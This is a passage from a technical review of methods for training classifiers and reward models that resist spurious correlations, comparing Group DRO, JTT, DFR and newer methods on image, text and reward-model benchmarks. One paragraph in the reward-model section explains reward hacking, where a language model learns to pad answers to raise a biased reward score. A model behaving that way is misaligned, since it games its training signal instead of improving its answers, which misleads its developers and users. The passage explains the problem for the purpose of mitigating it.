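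The number of labels needed can be small. In Nam and colleagues' comparison, JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when only 10% of the validation images had group labels, about the same as when all of them did. Its score dropped to 76.0% with 5%, or about 60 images. On CelebA, 5% was enough.

### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Another way to select a model without bias annotations is to use its lowest accuracy on any class. This requires only class labels and helps avoid models that perform poorly on a rare class. It can also help a minority group indirectly. In CelebA, blond men belong to the rarer class, so a model that predicts "blond" more readily may classify more of them correctly.

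The connection is weak, however, because blond men make up less than 6% of the blond class. Raising their accuracy by 40 percentage points would raise the accuracy of the class by little more than two. On the toy dataset, worst-class accuracy selects the wrong classifier, just as average accuracy does, because the background classifier gets 95% of each class right and the bird classifier gets 92%.

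Worst-class accuracy works better when the evaluation data break the correlation. If half of each type of bird appears on each background, the accuracy of a classifier that relies only on the background drops to 50% in both classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used worst-class accuracy in a similar situation, on a dataset of human actions whose test scenes differ from those in training. But collecting such data requires knowing which correlation to break. Even with such data, a classifier that gets 100% of waterbirds right on water and 60% on land scores 80% on waterbirds, and the criterion ranks it above one that scores 79% on both backgrounds.

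### Missing combinations

Reweighting needs at least some bias-conflicting examples, whether the groups are annotated or inferred. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without them, using photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. Shape was the label and colour was the spurious attribute. The training set contained every shape and every colour but not every combination. For example, it might include red cubes and blue spheres, while blue cubes appeared only in the test set. Most existing methods did no better than ERM.

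The researchers state two assumptions that usually connect training to testing in this field:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y, a) \text{ is uniform over all pairs of observed values}, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x \mid y, a) = p_{\text{train}}(x \mid y, a)$$

Reweighting imitates the uniform test distribution by multiplying each example's loss by $1/p_{\text{train}}(y,a)$. This fails for blue cubes because the training set contains none, so there is no example to weight and the weight itself would require dividing by zero. Neither assumption specifies which attribute $a$ is, so the identification problem also remains unsolved.

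Their alternative, logit adjustment, adds the shortcut to the model during training and removes it afterwards:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, a) \propto \exp\big(f_\theta(x)_y + \log p_{\text{train}}(y \mid a)\big)$$

On the toy dataset, a water background adds $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ to the score for "waterbird" relative to "landbird". This is the weight ERM would have learned for the background, so the network only has to supply the 2.44 that comes from the bird. For a blue object, the added term already rules out "cube", so the network doesn't need to learn that blue things are never cubes. At test time, the classifier uses $f_\theta$ alone.

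To do this without annotations, Tsirigotis and colleagues train an encoder without labels and fit a linear classifier to its features. They use this classifier's predictions in place of the attribute, both for the adjustment and for model selection. They report that theirs was the only method to improve consistently on ERM when combinations were missing. The method still assumes that a simple classifier on such features mostly picks up the bias.

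### Choosing the wrong groups

Complete annotations do not help if they record the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not remove the difference. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used to predict disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, accuracy was equal for both sexes.

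Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. A spurious attribute agreed with the label for 95% of one half of the population and 80% of the other. ERM was more accurate on the first half when the validation data had the same correlation, so a developer might therefore choose to train with the two halves as groups. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test data for the half with the lower accuracy, averaged over Group DRO and resampling.

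| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Halves | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Label and half | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Label and spurious attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label, spurious attribute and half | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the spurious attribute helped the worse half, but grouping by the halves themselves did not. Alloula and colleagues also conclude that bad groupings do harm. The differences from ERM in this table are too small to establish that, though other experiments, especially those with methods that alter the network's structure or features, showed clearer harm.

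Their explanation is that a grouping helps to the extent that some weighting of its groups can reproduce the unbiased test distribution. They measure the remaining distance by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and their figures correspond to

$$\min_w \; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{unbiased}} \,\|\, P^{w}_{\text{train}}\big)$$

The distance is 0.527 before any reweighting. Weighting the two halves cannot reduce it, because the spurious correlation is present in both. Weighting by label and spurious attribute reduces it to 0.113, and weighting by half as well reduces it to zero. Across datasets and the two methods, the distance correlated with performance on the unbiased test data at between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. Calculating it requires knowing the test distribution and every relevant attribute, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

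Errors in the labels of well-chosen groups did less damage. Group DRO and resampling lost accuracy once more than 10% of the annotations were wrong, but still beat ERM when 50% were wrong. Splitting good groups into smaller ones made no significant difference. The choice of groups also mattered for JTT, even though JTT uses groups only for model selection.

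## Comparisons of the objectives under shared conditions

On the three datasets that appear in both papers, Group DRO's best worst-group accuracies from 2019 are higher than those of ShortcutProbe:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2019 | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO, 2019 | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| ERM, 2025 | 80.3% | 45.6% | 67.0% |
| ShortcutProbe, 2025 | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% |

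These figures cannot show which objective is better. On Waterbirds, the two ERM baselines differ by 16.6 points and the two remedies by only 0.6, so other differences in training could easily explain the smaller gap. Comparing each method's gain over its own baseline does not solve this, because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. When Idrissi and colleagues reran Group DRO in 2021, it reached 87.1% on Waterbirds, which would put it below ShortcutProbe.

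The two methods also received different information. Group DRO used annotated training and validation images. ShortcutProbe used no annotations, but it refitted its last layer on half of the validation set.

Zheng and colleagues omit Group DRO from their main tables and report it only for NICO, where its average accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 90.5% for ShortcutProbe. They do not state whether they ran Group DRO themselves, and the figure may come from one of the two earlier papers whose data setup they follow. NICO is a poor test of Group DRO because its test contexts never occur in training.

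A direct test of Group DRO against ShortcutProbe would give both methods the same network, images and annotations. Researchers could, for example, refit the last layer on the same annotated images, once with Group DRO and once with ShortcutProbe's ratio of ordinary loss to shortcut loss, using the annotations to estimate the spurious directions. Zheng and colleagues report no such test. Three studies that trained several other objectives side by side did not include ShortcutProbe, and two of them predate it, but they allow a fairer comparison of Group DRO with adversaries, last-layer retraining and penalties on a known direction.

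### An adversary and Group DRO on skin lesions

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) compared methods on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which bandages appeared next to benign lesions but not malignant ones. They added bandages to a small number of malignant images to create a rare, bias-conflicting group. The other three groups had about 5,000 training images each.

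Their adversary was DANN (domain-adversarial training of neural networks), which uses the gradient reversal layer. The researchers trained it to predict from the features whether an image contained a bandage, sampling the rare group more often during training. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Method | Average | Malignant with bandage | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
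| Fixed group weights | 79.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| JTT | 79.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| DANN | 84.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| DFR | 87.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |
| Group DRO | 84.6% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| Group DRO with size correction | 86.6% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| DANN with Group DRO, then last-layer retraining | 86.3% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

Group DRO beat the adversary, but not in the way the researchers expected. Without the size correction, it raised the weights of the two groups without bandages rather than the weight of the rare group, malignant images with bandages. Because group DRO averages the loss within each group, these few images already counted as much as thousands of others. The network fitted them early, so their loss fell and group DRO shifted weight to the other groups. When the size correction was included, it dominated the weight updates and kept most of the weight on the rare group.

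DANN failed to remove bandage information from benign images with bandages. Kumar and colleagues suggest that bandages helped the main classifier so much that the adversary could not counteract their use. To test this, they kept the adversary but trained the main classifier with Group DRO, which made bandages less useful to it. The adversary then failed to predict whether images contained bandages, and images with and without them formed less distinct clusters in feature space.

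The adversary's accuracy is weak evidence for this explanation. Slightly more than half of the benign training images have bandages, so an adversary given only the diagnosis could predict "bandage" for every benign lesion and correctly classify all the benign images with bandages. The change in the clusters is stronger evidence. The benefit for accuracy is less clear, because the combined method beat Group DRO with the size correction by only 1.4 points on the worst group, and it also refitted the last layer on balanced data.

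JTT did no better than ERM because it relies on the biased network's mistakes to find the rare group, and only 1% to 3% of the images flagged this way belonged to that group. Most of the others were probably just hard to diagnose. DFR had the highest accuracy on the rare group, but a different group then became the worst, so its rank depends on whether rare-group or worst-group accuracy matters more.

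The order changed on a second dataset, Fitzpatrick, which has three diagnoses and six skin types. Its bias is much weaker, with malignant lesions making up 15.4% of the images of the lightest skin type and 9.6% of those of the darkest. DANN was slightly worse than ERM, with an average AUC of 0.787 against 0.810. Group DRO with the size correction raised the AUC for malignant lesions on the two darkest skin types from 0.810 to 0.877. But it lowered the average to 0.780, and the AUC for non-tumour lesions on the same skin types from 0.855 to 0.788. Fixed group weights had the higher AUC on the worst of the 18 groups (0.673 against 0.647), but this difference is within the variation between runs.

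### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, the largest comparison from this period, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best combination with three random seeds.

They begin by splitting the probability of a label into three factors:

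$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Here $x_{\text{core}}$ is the part of the input that defines the label. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, and unequal class sizes distort the third. In the toy dataset, a water background makes the second factor 19 times as large for "waterbird" as for "landbird".

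To measure how strong a spurious correlation is, Yang and colleagues use the normalised mutual information

$$\frac{2\, I(a; y)}{H(a) + H(y)},$$

which is 0 if the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The training group sizes give 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and only 0.04 for MultiNLI. The benchmark classes MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, in which some attribute values are simply rare. This may help to explain why the methods rank differently on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds.

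The main results use no bias annotations, even for validation. Group DRO and DFR therefore have to treat each class as a group, so these worst-group accuracies do not measure how well either method performs with true groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
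| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| DFR on classes | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

Group DRO with classes as the groups did about as well as sampling the classes equally often. When Yang and colleagues supplied attribute labels for the training data, Group DRO improved greatly, while ERM and JTT, which do not train on such labels, did not.

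The methods helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly at all with attribute imbalance or with attribute values missing from training. Training only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance, but balancing the data for the feature extractor gained 1.1 points there. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ERM learns good enough features therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of shift.

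Worst-class accuracy was a good criterion for deciding when to stop training. Across six datasets, which did not include Waterbirds, it gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when average accuracy was the criterion. The gap with worst-class accuracy was larger on CelebA, at 5.0 points. Zheng and colleagues later used the same criterion for ShortcutProbe.

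On CheXpert, ShortcutProbe's 75.0% is close to the benchmark's 74.7% for Group DRO on classes and 74.3% for class resampling, with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. The ERM baselines were 22.0% and 41.7%, so the conditions differed in other ways, but class balance may account for much of ShortcutProbe's gain on this dataset.

Papers that use CivilComments may even define its groups differently. Zheng and colleagues use four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity, and the smallest has 12,731 training comments. Yang and colleagues treat the eight identities separately, and their smallest group has 1,003. DFR with only class labels scored 76.6% in the first paper and 64.4% in the second.

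Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In medical diagnosis, a model could therefore have higher worst-group accuracy but raise more false alarms.

### Eight images per minority group

The 2023 benchmark did not cover two newer kinds of remedy, penalties on a known direction and training on altered images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both alongside Group DRO and DFR, with far less data than the usual benchmarks provide. They used five tasks:

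| Task | Label | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four tasks has two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the attribute matches the label for 98% of each class, giving a normalised mutual information of 0.86. In the asymmetric version, the attribute matches the label for 98% of only one class, and the other class is split evenly between the two attribute values, giving 0.28. Every minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real medical dataset of 1,507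 images, and the researchers did not alter its bias. Its smallest group has 93 training images.

For each version, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 with ERM, starting from random weights, and applied every correction to that same network. Besides DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, they tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds new training images:

1. A generative model alters each image until the biased network changes its answer.
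2. A teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too.
3. If it has not, the altered image keeps its original label and joins the training data.
4. The biased network's last layer trains on the enlarged dataset.

For example, if increasing the watermark's opacity is enough to make the network predict "smiling", the altered image shows an unsmiling face with an opaque watermark. This is a bias-conflicting example, which the original data lacked.

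CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher must solve the task without using the bias. In these experiments the teacher was another network trained on data with equal groups, so CFKD had information that the other methods did not. A human teacher would have to judge four altered images for each of the 1,000 originals, whereas annotating the attribute directly would take one judgement per original.

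The study is also not an independent test of CFKD. Bender was lead author on the 2023 paper about the method, and Delzer and Bender co-authored another in 2025. Other researchers developed the remaining four methods.

With true group labels for the methods that need them, worst-group accuracy on the test data was as follows:

| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
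| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
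| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Mean | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 35.8% |

Delzer and Bender rank the methods by the average of the four group accuracies instead. CFKD came first on six of the nine tasks, with a mean of 84.1%, followed by RR-ClArC at 78.9%, P-ClArC at 75.2%, Group DRO at 71.3% and DFR at 68.8%. The two strongest methods are the same on both measures, but P-ClArC's lead over Group DRO disappears when only the worst group counts. The four identical scores on Follicles reflect a test set of only about 150 images.

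Group DRO and DFR were both at a disadvantage in this comparison. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. In seven of the nine tasks, that network already classified every training image correctly, which left little loss to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues had also found little benefit from group DRO in this situation. DFR had no held-out data, so it used training images, which the network had usually memorised. In most tasks it used only 32 of them.

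DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially got 18% of them wrong. Its average group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD's 83.9%. The low ranks of DFR and Group DRO therefore apply to repairing a finished network with very few minority images. They do not show how Group DRO compares when used to train the original network, or how DFR does with held-out data.

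### True and inferred group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels inferred by SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). SpRAy makes a heatmap of what contributed to each prediction and clusters the heatmaps, in the hope that images classified by the spurious attribute end up together. Automatic clustering rarely produced usable labels, so they usually drew the clusters by hand. They also knew which attribute to look for, which many users would not.

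Even so, they found usable labels for only five of the nine tasks. The text of the paper lists the symmetric smiling task among those they dropped, but its tables show that they kept that version and dropped the asymmetric one. Averaged over the five tasks, the results with the two kinds of labels are:

| Method | Average group accuracy: true labels | Average group accuracy: inferred labels | Worst-group accuracy: true labels | Worst-group accuracy: inferred labels |
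|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 57.8% | 48.4% |

CFKD, which uses no group labels, reached 85.0% and 64.1% on the same tasks. With inferred labels, Group DRO's performance dropped the least and matched RR-ClArC's on the worst group. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that Group DRO tolerates many wrong annotations.

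Label errors cannot explain all of these changes. On Squares, SpRAy labelled more than 99% of the images correctly, yet with the inferred labels RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2% on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC's fell from 63.0% to 32.2% on the asymmetric version. Almost identical labels can therefore change a result by 20 or 30 points, so smaller differences between methods on a single task are weak evidence that one is better.

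### Choosing among models with two validation images per group

Much of this instability probably comes from model selection. The researchers chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation data, where each minority group had two images. Misclassifying one of these images lowers its group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5 points.

A large search can then find a good score by luck. P-ClArC's search covered 13 places in the network, two classes, two ways of estimating the direction and three options for condensing the features beforehand (by maximum, by average or not at all), giving at least 156 combinations. Suppose the task is symmetric and each model classifies 40% of both minority groups correctly. Each model then has a 2.6% chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If the models' errors were independent, the chance that at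 least one of 156 would do so would be 98%. In practice their errors are related, but the example shows how a model that still relies on the bias can be selected.

This happened to some extent in the experiments. On the asymmetric blond task, P-ClArC's validation score was highest when the projection followed the first layer, but its test score was highest when it followed the sixth. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test data, while a rejected model that differed only in how it estimated the direction had 81.1%. Selecting that model instead would have moved P-ClArC from last to third among the five methods.

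RR-ClArC had even more settings to search and was very sensitive to them. With inferred labels on the smiling task, its selected model scored 57.0%, while the model ranked twelfth in validation did about as well as the best one chosen with true labels. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, so they were less likely to fit the validation images by accident.

### Bias strength and the size of the minority group

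The methods rank almost in reverse order on the two versions of Camelyon17, although both contain the same kind of images. By average group accuracy, RR-ClArC was best on the symmetric version at 81.3%, and DFR was the weakest correction at 63.2%. On the asymmetric version, DFR was best at 81.8%, and RR-ClArC came last at 75.1%, slightly below the uncorrected network. Delzer and Bender found no general tendency for particular methods to do better on one version, so this reversal may be partly due to chance.

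In a dataset of fixed size, a stronger bias also leaves fewer bias-conflicting examples. In Park and colleagues' coloured digits, SCER's lead over Group DRO grew with the bias, but the share of bias-conflicting digits fell from 5% to 1%. To separate the two causes, researchers would also have to vary the dataset's size. With 100,000 images, the symmetric design would put 1,000 in each minority group across training and validation, which would remove most of the difficulties with DFR and model selection without weakening the correlation.

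### Several biases at once

Additional biases make minority groups smaller. With two classes and $k$ binary spurious attributes, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, or 8 for two attributes and 64 for five. If two independent attributes each matched the label for 98% of a class of 500 images, only 0.2 images would conflict with both on average. Group DRO could not estimate a loss for that group, and DFR could not build a balanced set.

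Penalties on known directions may scale better to several attributes. RR-ClArC would need one direction per attribute, which it can estimate from images with and without that attribute, so it would not need examples of every combination. CFKD can produce several altered versions of an image, each changing a different feature. The 2026 experiments labelled and tested one attribute at a time, so they do not support either advantage. The nearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes. On that dataset, Deng and colleagues' penalty on group averages improved Group DRO by 13 points.

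Even datasets designed around one bias can contain others. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only with healthy tissue. In the blond task, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. A method given labels only for hospital or gender does not explicitly train the network to ignore these cues. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the cues, so they could not measure how much any of the corrected networks still relied on them.

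## Use on language models and reward models

Many language models are trained partly on scores that another network, the reward model, gives their answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer people preferred. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or written in a certain style, the reward model can learn to score length or style instead of quality, much as a bird classifier can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird.

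### A score instead of a label

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^w$ and $y^l$ be the preferred and the rejected answer. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)\big],$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that people prefer $y^w$. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

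This second stage makes a spurious attribute more harmful than it is in classification, because training can shift the language model's answers towards those the reward model wrongly scores highly. A bird classifier's mistakes, by contrast, do not change the photographs it receives. If a reward model adds 0.2 to the score for every hundred words, five hundred words of padding raise the score by 1, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that the padded answer is preferred to the original. Raising the score through training without improving the answers is called reward hacking.

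Some bias annotations are much easier to obtain for text than for images. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects reward models for five style biases after training, measures length by counting characters. Agreement with a user's false claim is harder to annotate because someone has to know that the claim is false.

### Groups of answers, annotators and prompts

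In preference data, the spurious attribute is usually a difference between the two answers being compared. For length, a pair is bias-aligned if the preferred answer is longer and bias-conflicting if it is shorter.

Groups can also consist of annotators. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) argue that a single reward function cannot represent people with different preferences. Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer the brief answer and 30% always prefer the detailed one. Giving the brief answer a probability of 0.7 minimises the average loss, but leaves the majority with a loss of 0.36 and the minority with 1.20. Group DRO would choose 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. This treats the groups equally but removes no spurious attribute, because the annotators really do disagree. Sahu and Wells's method guards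 against every distribution of preferences within a set distance of the training data, without using named groups.

Prompts can be grouped by topic, language or difficulty. The most direct recent use of Group DRO in reinforcement learning for language models groups them by difficulty.

### Group DRO with groups based on difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, so they needed no reward model. Their baseline, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples four answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. The "group" in GRPO's name is the set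 of answers to one prompt and is unrelated to the groups in Group DRO.

The researchers' first method, Prompt-GDRO, works as follows:

1. For each prompt, estimate how often at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, using recent attempts.
2. Sort the prompts into bins by this success rate, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Move a prompt to another bin only when its rate has clearly crossed the boundary.
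3. Keep a running average $S_b$ of the mean loss in each bin, and give the bin a weight of $\exp(\eta S_b)$, with limits on extreme values.
4. Multiply the advantages of the answers by the weight of their prompt's bin.

The exponential weights come from Group DRO, but the groups change as the model improves.

Their other method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of answers per prompt while keeping the average at four. In the theory behind it, the number is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's gradients. If two equally large bins had variances of 1 and 9, their prompts would get two and six answers. Extra answers are useful on hard prompts because GRPO learns from differences in reward. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, every advantage is zero, so a larger weight has no effect. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance of getting both right and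 wrong answers is 19% with four attempts and 34% with eight.

The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct, across the paper's benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. They come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the models are small by current standards. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO raised single-attempt accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. A version with class-based groups reached 37.7%.

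Whether the weights follow difficulty is less clear. The advantages for a prompt sum to zero, so at the first update after sampling they add nothing to its average loss, however many answers are wrong. Under the printed definition, the loss then consists only of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the code follows that definition, a high bin loss does not necessarily mean a high error rate.

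Even with a perfect measure of difficulty, these groups would not isolate a spurious attribute. Suppose the longest option in a multiple-choice question is usually the right answer, and a model has learned to pick it. Questions where this works go into the bins with high success rates, while the exceptions go into the low bins along with questions that are hard for other reasons. Extra weight on the low bins might weaken the shortcut, as JTT's extra weight on mistakes can, but the benchmarks in the table measure reasoning and do not test whether it does.

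The same applies to *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026), which gives more weight to the stretches of an answer with the highest loss. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.4 points over the same training without DRO. Jin et al. contrast their method with group-robust preference optimisation (2024), which maximises performance on the worst group and, like the original Group DRO, needs group labels.

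### RobustDebias and social stereotypes

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) applied DRO to stereotypes in BERT and three related models, all small language models that learn by predicting hidden words. They fine-tuned the models on 157,076 template sentences about gender, race or religion, hiding the word for the person described.

RobustDebias compresses the model's features with a separate autoencoder, then divides the sentences into six latent groups based on the compressed features. The autoencoder's training gives more weight to sentences about the rarer kinds of bias. Fine-tuning then concentrates on the largest losses within the latent groups. The method requires labels for the kind of bias each sentence concerns, but not for whether the sentence is stereotypical.

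The main measure is how often a model prefers a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one, where 50% means no overall preference. TopK-AE, an earlier method, also uses latent groups but no information about the kind of bias.

| Model | ERM | Group DRO | TopK-AE | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa | 65.1% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 54.9% |
| DistilBERT | 59.2% | 58.8% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
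| ALBERT | 62.4% | 60.6% | 56.6% | 55.9% |

RobustDebias came closest to 50% for every model, and models trained with it favoured meaningful over meaningless completions at least as much as those trained with ERM. But TopK-AE achieved most of the improvement. Using information about the kind of bias added only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and 1.0 to 2.0 on a larger dataset where gender, race and religion were minority topics. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per method, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

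The comparison with Group DRO is also doubtful. The paper's formula for that baseline weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average that ERM minimises. Yet the RoBERTa results for Group DRO and ERM differ by 6.5 points, so either the code used another formula or single runs vary a lot.

The choice of groups also limits the Group DRO baseline. One group contains all sentences about religion, for example, whatever they imply about religious people. A model could have equal losses on sentences about religion and gender and still prefer "his" to "her" after "doctor". RobustDebias's latent groups might separate sentences by what they imply, but its objective does not require this.

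### A worked example: an information penalty on length

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise a chosen attribute directly. Their method, DIR, takes the difference $\Delta h$ between the reward model's features for the preferred and the rejected answer. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict from $\Delta h$ a label $b$, which for length records whether the preferred answer is longer. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the reward model minimises

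$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \left[ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \ln q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} \ln q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i) \right]$$

The bracket estimates the mutual information between the features and the label. It compares how well $q$ predicts each pair's own label with how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. The paper prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would reward the model for encoding length, but its text and results indicate that this is a misprint.

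Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs, and $q$ always gives probability 0.9 to the correct label. The first term is $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$. In the second term, half the labels match the prediction and half do not, so the average is $0.5 \ln 0.9 + 0.5 \ln 0.1 = -1.20$. The penalty is 1.10. If training removes the information about length, $q$ can do no better than give each label probability 0.5, so both terms become $-0.69$ and the penalty is zero.

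As with an attribute adversary, a penalty of zero may also mean that $q$ is too weak. Li and colleagues call the bracketed term an upper bound on the information, but the bound depends on $q$ being accurate, so they update $q$ before each update of the reward model.

DIR avoids one problem with the unconditional adversary. The preferred answer always comes first in $\Delta h$, so the penalty compares only pairs with the same outcome. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly makes the same prediction for all of them, so that prediction contains no information about $b$. The penalty is close to requiring independence within each class, but it is stricter because it applies to the features and not just the predictions.

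### From the reward model to the final language model

Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, formatting and the phrase "Yes, you are right." They added the phrase to 40% of the training data, where it appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time. For formatting, they added a small number of pairs with a bold or list version falsely labelled as better.

| Measure on the reward model | Standard training | DIR |
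|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Accuracy when the rejected answer begins with the phrase | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| How often bold answers win (ideally 50%) | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| How often list answers win (ideally 50%) | 92.5% | 52.0% |

The correction has a large effect on formatting, but so does deleting the false pairs, which gave 49.0% and 52.5%. Deletion requires knowing which pairs are false. It also lowered accuracy on all four parts of a general test by about 4 to 8 points, a surprising loss from removing about 2% of the data. The correction has a modest effect on length, which accounts for 28% of the variance in scores before the correction and 22% after it.

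When DIR penalised length and the phrase together, it scored 84.4% accuracy on the phrase test, losing most of the gain from penalising the phrase alone. The combined version still did better than standard training on both biases.

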